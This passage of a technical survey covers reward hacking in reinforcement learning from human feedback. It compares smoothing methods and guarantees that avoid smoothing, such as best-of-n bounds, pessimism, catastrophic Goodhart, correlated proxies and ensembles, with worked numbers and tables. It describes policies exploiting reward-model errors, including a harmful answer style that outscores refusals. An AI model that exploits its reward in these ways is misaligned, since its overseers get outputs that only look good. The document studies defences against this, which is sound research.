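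Averaging also blurs correct distinctions. Suppose the input is a number, and the correct score is −1 below zero and 1 above it. With σ = 0.25, the averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of about 3.2, but an input of 0.1, which should score 1, scores 0.31. With σ = 1, the constant falls to 0.8 and the score to 0.08.

For classifiers, the technique is called randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier returns whichever verdict the original gives most often on noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that with two possible verdicts, the smoothed verdict can't change within a distance of

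R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability of the more common verdict, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, if a classifier accepts 90 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.64. At a distance of 0.3 the acceptance rate could be as low as 75 percent, and at 0.64 it could fall to 50 percent, where the verdict may switch. An acceptance rate of 99 percent gives a radius of 1.16, and 60 percent gives 0.13.

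Developers have to estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius they can certify. If the classifier accepts all of 1,000 noisy copies, they can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.993. The radius is then 1.23, and certifying one input takes 1,000 evaluations. As with AI judges, theorems that need a Lipschitz score apply to the average, not the majority verdict.

More noise made the classifiers less accurate in tests on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67 percent, and the method certified correct predictions within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of images. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44 percent, and the method certified a radius of 3 for only 12 percent. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based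 Randomized Smoothing*, also attribute small radii to the damage strong noise does to images. Their method divides the pixels into groups to keep images more recognizable under noise.

### Certifying the direction of an update

Ono and colleagues apply the idea of a certified radius to a reward model's weights instead of its input. A response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the responses sampled for the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so if the sign is wrong, training changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

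Let A be a response's advantage, h its features in the reward model and h̄ the average features of the group. The smallest change to the final weights that can reverse the sign of A has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

This follows from algebra, so the method needs no noisy copies. If two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features lie at distances of 3 and 12 from the average, their radii are 0.2 and 0.05 respectively.

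The method, called SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1. Training therefore makes the second response less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average. The method chooses ε for each batch so that a fixed share of responses (40 percent in one test) gets a negative multiplier.

The certificate guarantees that changing the final weights by less than Δ won't reverse the sign, but not that the sign is correct or that similar texts get similar scores. Δ is the difference in score between a response and the group average, divided by the distance between them in the reward model's feature space. SignCert-PO therefore treats a response as most reliable when the score is steepest in that space. This seems at odds with the view that sharp peaks are errors, but the gradient regularization of Ackermann and colleagues measures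 steepness in the policy's parameters, so the two methods don't directly conflict.

The table shows how often a larger model scored the policy's response above a human-written one, in percent.

| Task and policy | KL penalty only | Best other method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
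| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 3B | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings and added almost no training time. On summaries, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50 percent with the KL penalty alone but stayed around 60 percent with SignCert-PO. The radius also predicted fairly well which signs would stay the same when the whole reward model changed, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

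However, the largest gain is over the weak baseline noted earlier, and Ackermann's team did slightly better (62.2 percent) with a KL penalty alone. SignCert-PO also doesn't replace that penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty to a tenth of its strength, the true reward collapsed both with and without their method.

### Flattening image rewards

Image generators can also learn to raise a reward model's score while their pictures get worse. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* proposes to train them on the lowest score within a small radius ρ of each image:

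min r(x + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ

To approximate this minimum, the algorithm changes the image by one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then uses the reward model's gradient at the altered image. It also applies a similar worst-case change to the generator's parameters. The reward model needs no retraining.

Replacing each score with the lowest score within a given radius removes narrow peaks but doesn't make the reward Lipschitz. If the score jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0, the minimum over a radius of 0.1 makes the same jump at x = 0.1. Gaussian averaging, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would turn the jump into a slope.

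The researchers tested whether sharp rewards are less accurate by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on one reward model, HPSv2. During training, they measured sharpness as the average gap between an image's score and the lowest score among nearby images. Sharpness correlated negatively with scores from two other reward models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). The researchers used these two models as proxies for human preference, but the models may share some of HPSv2's errors. The measurements also come from successive stages of training, so something else that changed during training could have affected both sharpness and image quality.

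Flattening the reward improved the results. With the AlignProp training algorithm, on one set of prompts, the HPSv2 score rose from 24.9 to 32.0, PickScore from 20.2 to 21.5 and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. Gains were mostly smaller for algorithms that already did well. The score being optimized also rose, so the method may help partly by improving optimization, not only by preventing reward hacking. The researchers also asked 17 people to compare images, but consider this study too small to be conclusive.

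The best radius for the images was 0.01. At 0.1, the HPSv2 score was lower than without flattening (31.20 compared with 31.31), and so was PickScore (22.25 compared with 22.33). The differences are small, but they fit the expectation that too much smoothing removes useful information.

### Penalizing jumps between tokens

A text reward model produces a number at every token, but developers normally train and use only the last one. The earlier numbers are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them as well, with a penalty on the difference between the scores at adjacent tokens:

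Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)², summed over the tokens k of a response

Training treats the later score in each pair as fixed and moves the earlier one toward it. Ideally, each score then equals the expected final score given the text so far. A second penalty pulls every intermediate score toward the final one.

Such scores should still jump when a token reveals something important. If half of all responses end with a score of 1 and half with −1, the squared changes in score within a response must add up to 1 on average. If the total were lower, the intermediate scores would no longer match the expected final score.

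With small weights on both penalties, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response in 84.7 percent of cases when given only the first half of each, up from 51.1 percent without the penalties. Its accuracy on full responses was 92.5 percent, compared with 92.6 percent without them. The next table shows the results when Nikulkov used only the penalty on adjacent tokens and increased its weight.

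| Weight of penalty | Accuracy, full responses | Accuracy, first halves | Average squared jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 0.01 |

These are the clearest measurements of the trade-off between smoothness and accuracy. The average squared jump fell by more than 99 percent, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. But at the highest weight, the error rate on full responses rose from 7.4 to 12.7 percent.

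A moderately smoothed score can still reveal a wrong step in a proof. In one example, a solution claimed "2y = 2, so y = 2". The score stayed flat through the two correct steps before the error, then dropped sharply. Results were weaker across the many problems in ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A version of the 8B model trained on math data scored 44.9 out of 100, while a 7B model trained on labels for individual steps scored 73.5.

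The penalty only compares neighboring positions within one response, so two complete responses that differ by a single word can still get very different final scores. The new reward model also didn't produce a better policy in reinforcement learning. An AI judge preferred the policy trained with it in 33.7 percent of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 34.3 percent. The practical benefit was that one network could serve as both reward model and value model, which cut peak memory use by 27 percent.

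### What smoothing cannot guarantee

Smoothing a proxy can satisfy a theorem's premises about the proxy, such as the β-smoothness in Proposition 3.3 of Ackermann and colleagues. It has no effect on the premises about the true reward in Proposition 3.4 and the guarantees for safe exploration. Smoothing can also remove the sharp pairs that indicate error under Proposition 3.4 without making the proxy's scores more accurate.

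Too small a constant forces errors. Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and their true scores differ by g. A proxy with constant L̂ can separate them by at most L̂ · d, so at least one of its scores must be wrong by

(g − L̂ · d) / 2

or more. If an embedding places the two mushroom sentences 0.05 apart, as in the earlier example, L̂ has to be at least 40, which limits σ to 0.02. Noise with σ = 0.25 reduces L̂ to about 3.2, so at least one of the two scores is wrong by 0.92 or more.

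Robotics provides further evidence that the right amount of smoothing depends on the task. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalized steepness in the network that estimates long-run value for a four-legged robot. The strongest penalty lowered the network's estimated local Lipschitz constant from 5.3 to 0.18, but the penalties that worked best overall were 0.001 for a bounding gait and 0.00005 for trotting.

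For bounding, the 0.001 penalty raised the average reward from 11.3 to 14.2 in the normal simulation. But under the largest changes in weight and friction, the worst average reward fell from 9.0 to 3.1. The method also trained the robot against unfavorable nearby states, so smoothing may not be the only cause of either change. Chen and colleagues note that smoothing the value network is justified if the true value function is Lipschitz, and that sudden impacts can violate the conditions that make it Lipschitz.

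A small constant in embedding space also doesn't ensure that texts with the same meaning get the same score. Newhouse and colleagues define the distance between two texts as the largest difference between their token embeddings at any position. Replacing "safe" with "harmless" could therefore count as a larger change than replacing it with "unsafe", depending on the three words' learned embeddings. A paraphrase that reorders the sentence changes the token at almost every position, so it can be as far from the original as a sentence with the opposite meaning.

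Developers who want a model to give the same score to texts with the same meaning have to train it directly to do so, for example with the paraphrase penalty tested on reWordBench, though that penalty also lowers accuracy.

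## Guarantees that do not need smoothness

A developer who can't establish a useful Lipschitz constant can turn to other guarantees. Most of these start from the proxy's average error on responses from the reference policy, which the developer can estimate from a modest random sample. They also need a premise that keeps optimization from concentrating on the rare responses where the error is large.

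### Best-of-n and the density ratio

The density ratio of a response is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling caps this ratio at n. It can return a response y only if y is among the n samples, and each sample equals y with probability π_ref(y), so

P(best-of-n returns y) ≤ n · π_ref(y)

Let e(y) be the size of the proxy's error on y. Multiplying both sides by e(y) and adding up over all responses gives

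average e under best-of-n ≤ n · (average e under the reference policy)

An average error of 0.02 therefore becomes at most 0.32 at n = 16. The proof never compares two responses, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between texts, and the bound holds even if the proxy's score changes abruptly at every token.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Suppose all responses are equally good, and the proxy overrates 2 percent of them by one point and scores the rest correctly. Best-of-16 returns an overrated response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 28 percent of the time.

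The loss in true reward is the gap between the proxy's choice and the truly best of the same 16 responses. The same cap on the density ratio applies to picking the best response, so the proxy's average error there is also at most 0.32, and the loss is at most the sum of the two errors, 0.64. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from n = 25 on.

The weak point is the average error of 0.02. To measure it, people have to score a random sample of the reference policy's responses, and the measurement misses any mistake they share with the reward model. The prompts also have to be the kind that users will send, and the average can hide a much larger error on a single prompt.

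### What a KL limit allows

The KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the density ratio. A ratio of at most 16 therefore implies a KL divergence of at most ln 16, about 2.77. But a policy can meet this KL limit and still make a few responses thousands of times more likely. The table shows how large the average error can become if the proxy overrates some responses by one point and is otherwise exact.

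| Share of overrated responses | Ratio at most 16 | KL at most 2.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000016 | 0.24 |

Making the flaw a hundred times rarer divides the first bound by 100 but lowers the second only from 0.37 to 0.24. This is because the KL divergence needed to make a response more likely grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity.

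A KL limit gives more protection if large errors are rare enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite a proof that the average of a sub-Gaussian reward, whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, can rise by at most an amount proportional to √KL. The same bound applies to errors. Measuring an error's standard deviation is not enough to show how far its average can rise. At a KL divergence of 2.77, the average of a bell-shaped error with standard deviation 0.01 can rise by about 0.024, but an error of one point on one response in 10,000 has the same standard deviation and its average can rise by 0.37.

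Capping the ratio sacrifices little proxy reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average proxy reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence, then tested several methods on summaries and on prompts that invite harmful answers. Best-of-n, which caps the ratio at n, came close to this limit throughout, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. However, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt to reach the high end of the KL range, and a ratio cap of 10,000 gives almost no protection.

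### Choosing n, and a safer way to sample

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how the regret of best-of-n depends on n. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, and let C measure coverage, as the average density ratio of a good policy on its own responses. If the good policy picks evenly from the best sixteenth of the reference policy's responses, C is 16. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret compared with that policy is at most about

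C/n + √n · ε

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.26 at n = 100, 0.22 at n = 200 and 1.0 at n = 10,000. The increase is not an artifact of the proof, since Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the regret really does grow in proportion to √n · ε.

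They also propose a sampler, InferenceTimePessimism, whose regret is at most about √C · ε, or 0.04 in the example. No algorithm that only samples and scores responses can guarantee much less. It returns y with probability

π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where r̂ is the proxy reward, β sets the degree of caution, and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's weight thus grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the example from the beginning, the proxy overrated one response in 10,000 by one point, and a KL penalty with τ = 0.1 led the policy to produce it 69 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the new sampler produces it 0.11 percent of the time.

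Extra samples only bring the algorithm closer to this formula, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's stayed roughly level. But the best β depends on C and ε, and C is hard to measure because nobody has the good policy.

### Penalizing what the data don't cover

Pessimism applies the same caution to a fixed dataset. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) study agents that learn from past records and can't try anything new. Their algorithm estimates the value of each action and subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are sparse.

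Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of action A with an average reward of 0.7 and two trials of action B with an average of 1.0. An ordinary algorithm picks B, even though its higher average may be due to luck. If the algorithm instead subtracts a penalty of 1/√(number of trials) from each average, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.29, so it picks A.

The premise is that the true value of every action lies within the penalty Γ of its estimate. For a single decision, the guarantee follows in three steps:

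1. The chosen action's true value is at least its penalized score.
2. That score is at least the penalized score of the best action.
3. The best action's penalized score is at most 2Γ below its true value, where Γ is the penalty for the best action.

The loss is therefore at most 2Γ, or about 0.06 if A is the best action. This bound includes only the penalty for the best action, so it is no weaker when bad actions are missing from the data. Conservative objective models also lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs, but their proof assumes that the score is Lipschitz.

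Jin and colleagues assume that the data come from the environment where the agent will act, and that each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. The first assumption fails for a chatbot whose users have different preferences from its annotators.

A valid penalty is harder to obtain. Counting trials doesn't work for long texts, because almost every response in a dataset occurs only once. Jin and colleagues derive a penalty for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. But a linear reward is automatically Lipschitz in those features, so this version of the theorem assumes more than smoothness. Li, Yi and colleagues also assume a linear reward in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026). They remark that strict coverage conditions rarely hold in high-dimensional settings, and they use a weaker one. But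 the training they analyze has access to the true reward, so their bound doesn't address reward hacking.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids separate penalties for each action. Its method starts with a class of candidate value functions, such as all those a given network can represent. For each policy, it keeps the candidates that roughly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data, meaning that the value of a state and action matches the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It rates the policy by the lowest starting value that any of these candidates gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest rating.

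The function class must satisfy realizability and completeness. Realizability means that the class contains a good approximation to every policy's true value function. Completeness means that computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from any function in the class gives a result close to some function in the class.

In return, the theorem needs less coverage than a density ratio would suggest, because it depends only on how much larger a candidate's Bellman error can be on the policy's responses than on the data. If no function in the class can distinguish the two sets, the error may be hardly any larger, even when the policy never repeats a response from the data. Like a Lipschitz constant in other theorems, the choice of class limits how differently the value can behave on new inputs.

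Realizability is less plausible with a small function class, but enlarging the class weakens the guarantee until it is empty. The algorithm's tolerance for squared Bellman error, measured relative to the largest possible one, is at least 139 · ln(number of functions)/(number of examples). A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent up to 2^(16 billion) functions, so the tolerance rules out no functions until there are about 1.5 trillion examples. Counting functions usually overstates how much data a network needs, but this form of the theorem gives no tighter bound for a model of that size.

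### Pessimistic best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative in practice and penalize individual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A new response with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so they subtract the error from its score.

The table shows accuracy in percent for responses from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

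| Task | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline. But on the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked best. This makes sense for tasks with one correct answer in a set format, where an unusual response has often broken the format. It is less promising for an essay or a research idea, where the best response may be unusual.

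The theory's setting is very different from language, since it represents responses as Gaussian vectors and assumes that the true and proxy rewards are both linear. The proxy is exactly right within one subspace, and all of its errors come from directions outside it. Ordinary best-of-n then loses a fixed fraction of the achievable reward, 29 percent if the proxy's errors vary as much as the true reward, while the fraction lost by the penalized version shrinks to zero as n grows. However, the true reward of ordinary best-of-n still rises with n in this model, so the theory doesn't reproduce the decline that the penalty is meant to prevent.

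The proof also uses smoothness. To show that the prediction error is a reliable warning for all responses at once, Yu and colleagues cover a sphere with points and use the fact that the predicting network and its target are Lipschitz on it. They derive this property from the networks' random weights, so it isn't an extra assumption about what people want. But the derivation applies to an idealized network with one trained layer, whereas the experiments used ten layers of a real reward model.

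### Low training error and high regret

Without a cap on the density ratio, a low average error guarantees very little. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* calls the combination of low training error and high regret "error-regret mismatch" and illustrates it with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be very rare in the training data.

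This is the earlier problem of a rare overrated response. Suppose a refusal deserves a score of 1 and a harmful answer 0, but the reward model gives 1.1 to one harmful style that makes up a millionth of the training responses. The average error is about 0.000001, yet the highest-scoring policy has a regret of 1.

Lukas calls a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below a chosen limit leads to a policy with acceptably low regret. If the distribution gives every possible response some probability, a low enough limit makes it safe. But that limit depends on the probability of the rarest response, and in the example it is about one in a million.

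For a fixed limit on average error, there may be no safe distribution. With 51 harmful styles, at least one must make up less than 2 percent of the training responses, however the developer collects them. A reward model can then prefer that style to a refusal and still keep its average error within 0.02.

Another theorem extends the problem to training with a KL penalty, if every prompt has a bad response that is unlikely enough under the reference policy. With τ = 0.1, a style that the reference policy uses once in a million responses makes up half the output after training if its score exceeds that of a refusal by 1.38. If the style is as rare as one in a trillion, the required lead only doubles, while the style's contribution to the average error falls by a factor of more than 600,000. By contrast, best-of-16 would return the one-in-a-million style at most 0.0016 percent of the time.

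These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and describes the results as weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. Still, harmless edits reversed reward models' preferences in tests, which suggests that errors on unusual phrasing are common.

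### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors so far had a limited size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be arbitrarily large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

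The construction makes very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy. A policy that raises the probability of a reward above 10,000 to 0.001 increases the average reward by more than 10, and its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.02. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 0.00001 increases the average by at least as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

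If the proxy's extreme rewards are errors, the policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its proxy reward rises sharply but its true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With an ordinary KL penalty, they expect the outcome to depend on how training proceeds, and think the policy will more likely move far from the reference policy, which may still raise the true reward. But they consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in many other setups, such as training with a fixed limit on KL divergence. Capping the reward prevents it, but a cap can misrepresent a goal such as profit, where rare large gains matter.

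Kwa and colleagues then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored very highly, and the best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points but require a KL divergence of 13, because the sequence was so improbable.

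This is reassuring about these two models, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show behavior that occurs once in a million responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also measured proxy rewards rather than errors.

For light-tailed errors, they prove that the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, but only if the true reward is unbounded and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that the errors are independent, because real policies do get worse under strong optimization even though the tails look light. In one of their examples, the errors depend on the true reward and the result fails. The true reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the proxy makes errors, with standard deviation 2, only on responses within one point of average. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre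 responses with large positive errors, so further selection brings the true reward back to average.

The later paper *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) confirms that tails matter. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm, and proves that the tail of the error determines which one applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a complication by dropping the independence assumption. In its heavy-tailed example, the largest errors occur on the worst items, so selection drives the true goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Among items whose measured value exceeds 100, it averages about 0.0001 for one tail and 0.000001 for a lighter one, compared with 1 among all items.

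They also study a true goal G and an error ξ that both follow bell curves but may be correlated. Among items whose measured value exceeds a high threshold m, the average of G is about

m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(G + ξ)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the coefficient of m positive, so more selection always helps. Without that assumption, more selection can hurt even when the tails are light. With Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the goal gets steadily worse as m grows. A reward model that overrates padding could behave like this if padded answers are also worse.

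### Correlated proxies

A guarantee can assume a correlation between the proxy and the true reward instead of smoothness. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that this correlation has a known value r on the reference policy's behavior. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever reward function with that correlation is worst for the current policy.

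Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If P is the policy's average proxy reward, its average true reward is at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

Here χ² is the average of the squared density ratio under the reference policy, minus 1. The second term is the most the unknown remainder can subtract.

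The formula also applies to best-of-n. Suppose the proxy's scores follow a bell curve and r = 0.7. Best-of-4 then improves the true reward by at least 0.38 standard deviations. For best-of-16, the lower bound is −0.22, so it might do worse than the reference policy. With r = 0.9, best-of-16 improves the true reward by at least 0.70 standard deviations.

Developers can estimate the correlation r by having people score a random sample of responses, which makes this one of the more testable premises. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. They acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing r. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee doesn't hold.

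The policy must also never do anything that the reference policy can't do, because correlation gives no information about such behavior. Some of the trained policies did reach states that the reference policy can't reach, and the evaluation excluded those runs from the worst-case scores. In one of five test environments, a language model was trained on scores from a 70-million-parameter model, while an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. The new method had a better worst-case reward there than an ensemble of reward models, which improved only slightly on the reference policy.

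### Ensembles and shared errors

Ensembles average several reward models so that individual errors cancel out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the true reward of a policy trained on the average of k models approaches that of a policy trained on the average of infinitely many, with a gap proportional to 1/√k. The proof treats the models as independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs, and requires bounded rewards.

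If the average over many reward models converges to the true reward, a large ensemble removes reward hacking. But if each model adds 0.1 points for padding and has an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging nine models cuts that standard deviation to 0.1 and leaves the padding bonus unchanged. Adding more models then only makes the policy converge more reliably on padded answers. Models fine-tuned from the same base model probably share many such errors.

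The rate is also less useful than it looks, because its proof relies on the Lipschitz bound between reward functions discussed earlier. The worst-case constant in that bound is about 7.4 at τ = 1 and 5 billion at τ = 0.1. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, getting the bound on the gap down to 0.1 takes about 120 models at τ = 1 and 5 · 10^19 at τ = 0.1.

### The premises compared

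| Result | Main premise | How to check it | Does it hold for open-ended text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n ratio bound | Low average proxy error on reference responses | Have people score a random sample | Yes, where people can judge responses; useful only for small n |
| InferenceTimePessimism (Huang and colleagues) | Low squared error; good responses aren't too rare | Score a sample; coverage is hard to measure | Plausible for tasks the reference policy sometimes does well |
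| Pessimistic value iteration (Jin and colleagues) | A valid penalty for every action | Test the error bars on new data | Unproven, because the known penalty needs linear rewards |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism (Xie and colleagues) | The function class is realizable and complete | No direct test | Doubtful for small classes; too much data for large ones |
| Penalized best-of-n (Yu and colleagues) | Linear rewards, Gaussian responses, errors only in unfamiliar directions | Look for errors on typical responses | No, though the method worked on tasks with set answers |
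| Safe training distribution (Lukas) | Average error below a limit set by the rarest response | Compare the error with that limit | No, the limit is far too low |
| KL penalty with light tails (Kwa and colleagues) | Light-tailed errors, independent of an unbounded true reward | Sample and search for extreme scores | Light tails perhaps, independence probably not |
| Robust training with correlated proxies (Liu and colleagues) | Known correlation; no behavior new to the reference policy | Correlate proxy scores with human scores | Yes for small changes to the policy |
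| Reward ensembles (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Independent models without a shared bias | Have people judge responses that all the models rate highly | Unlikely if the models share a base model or data |
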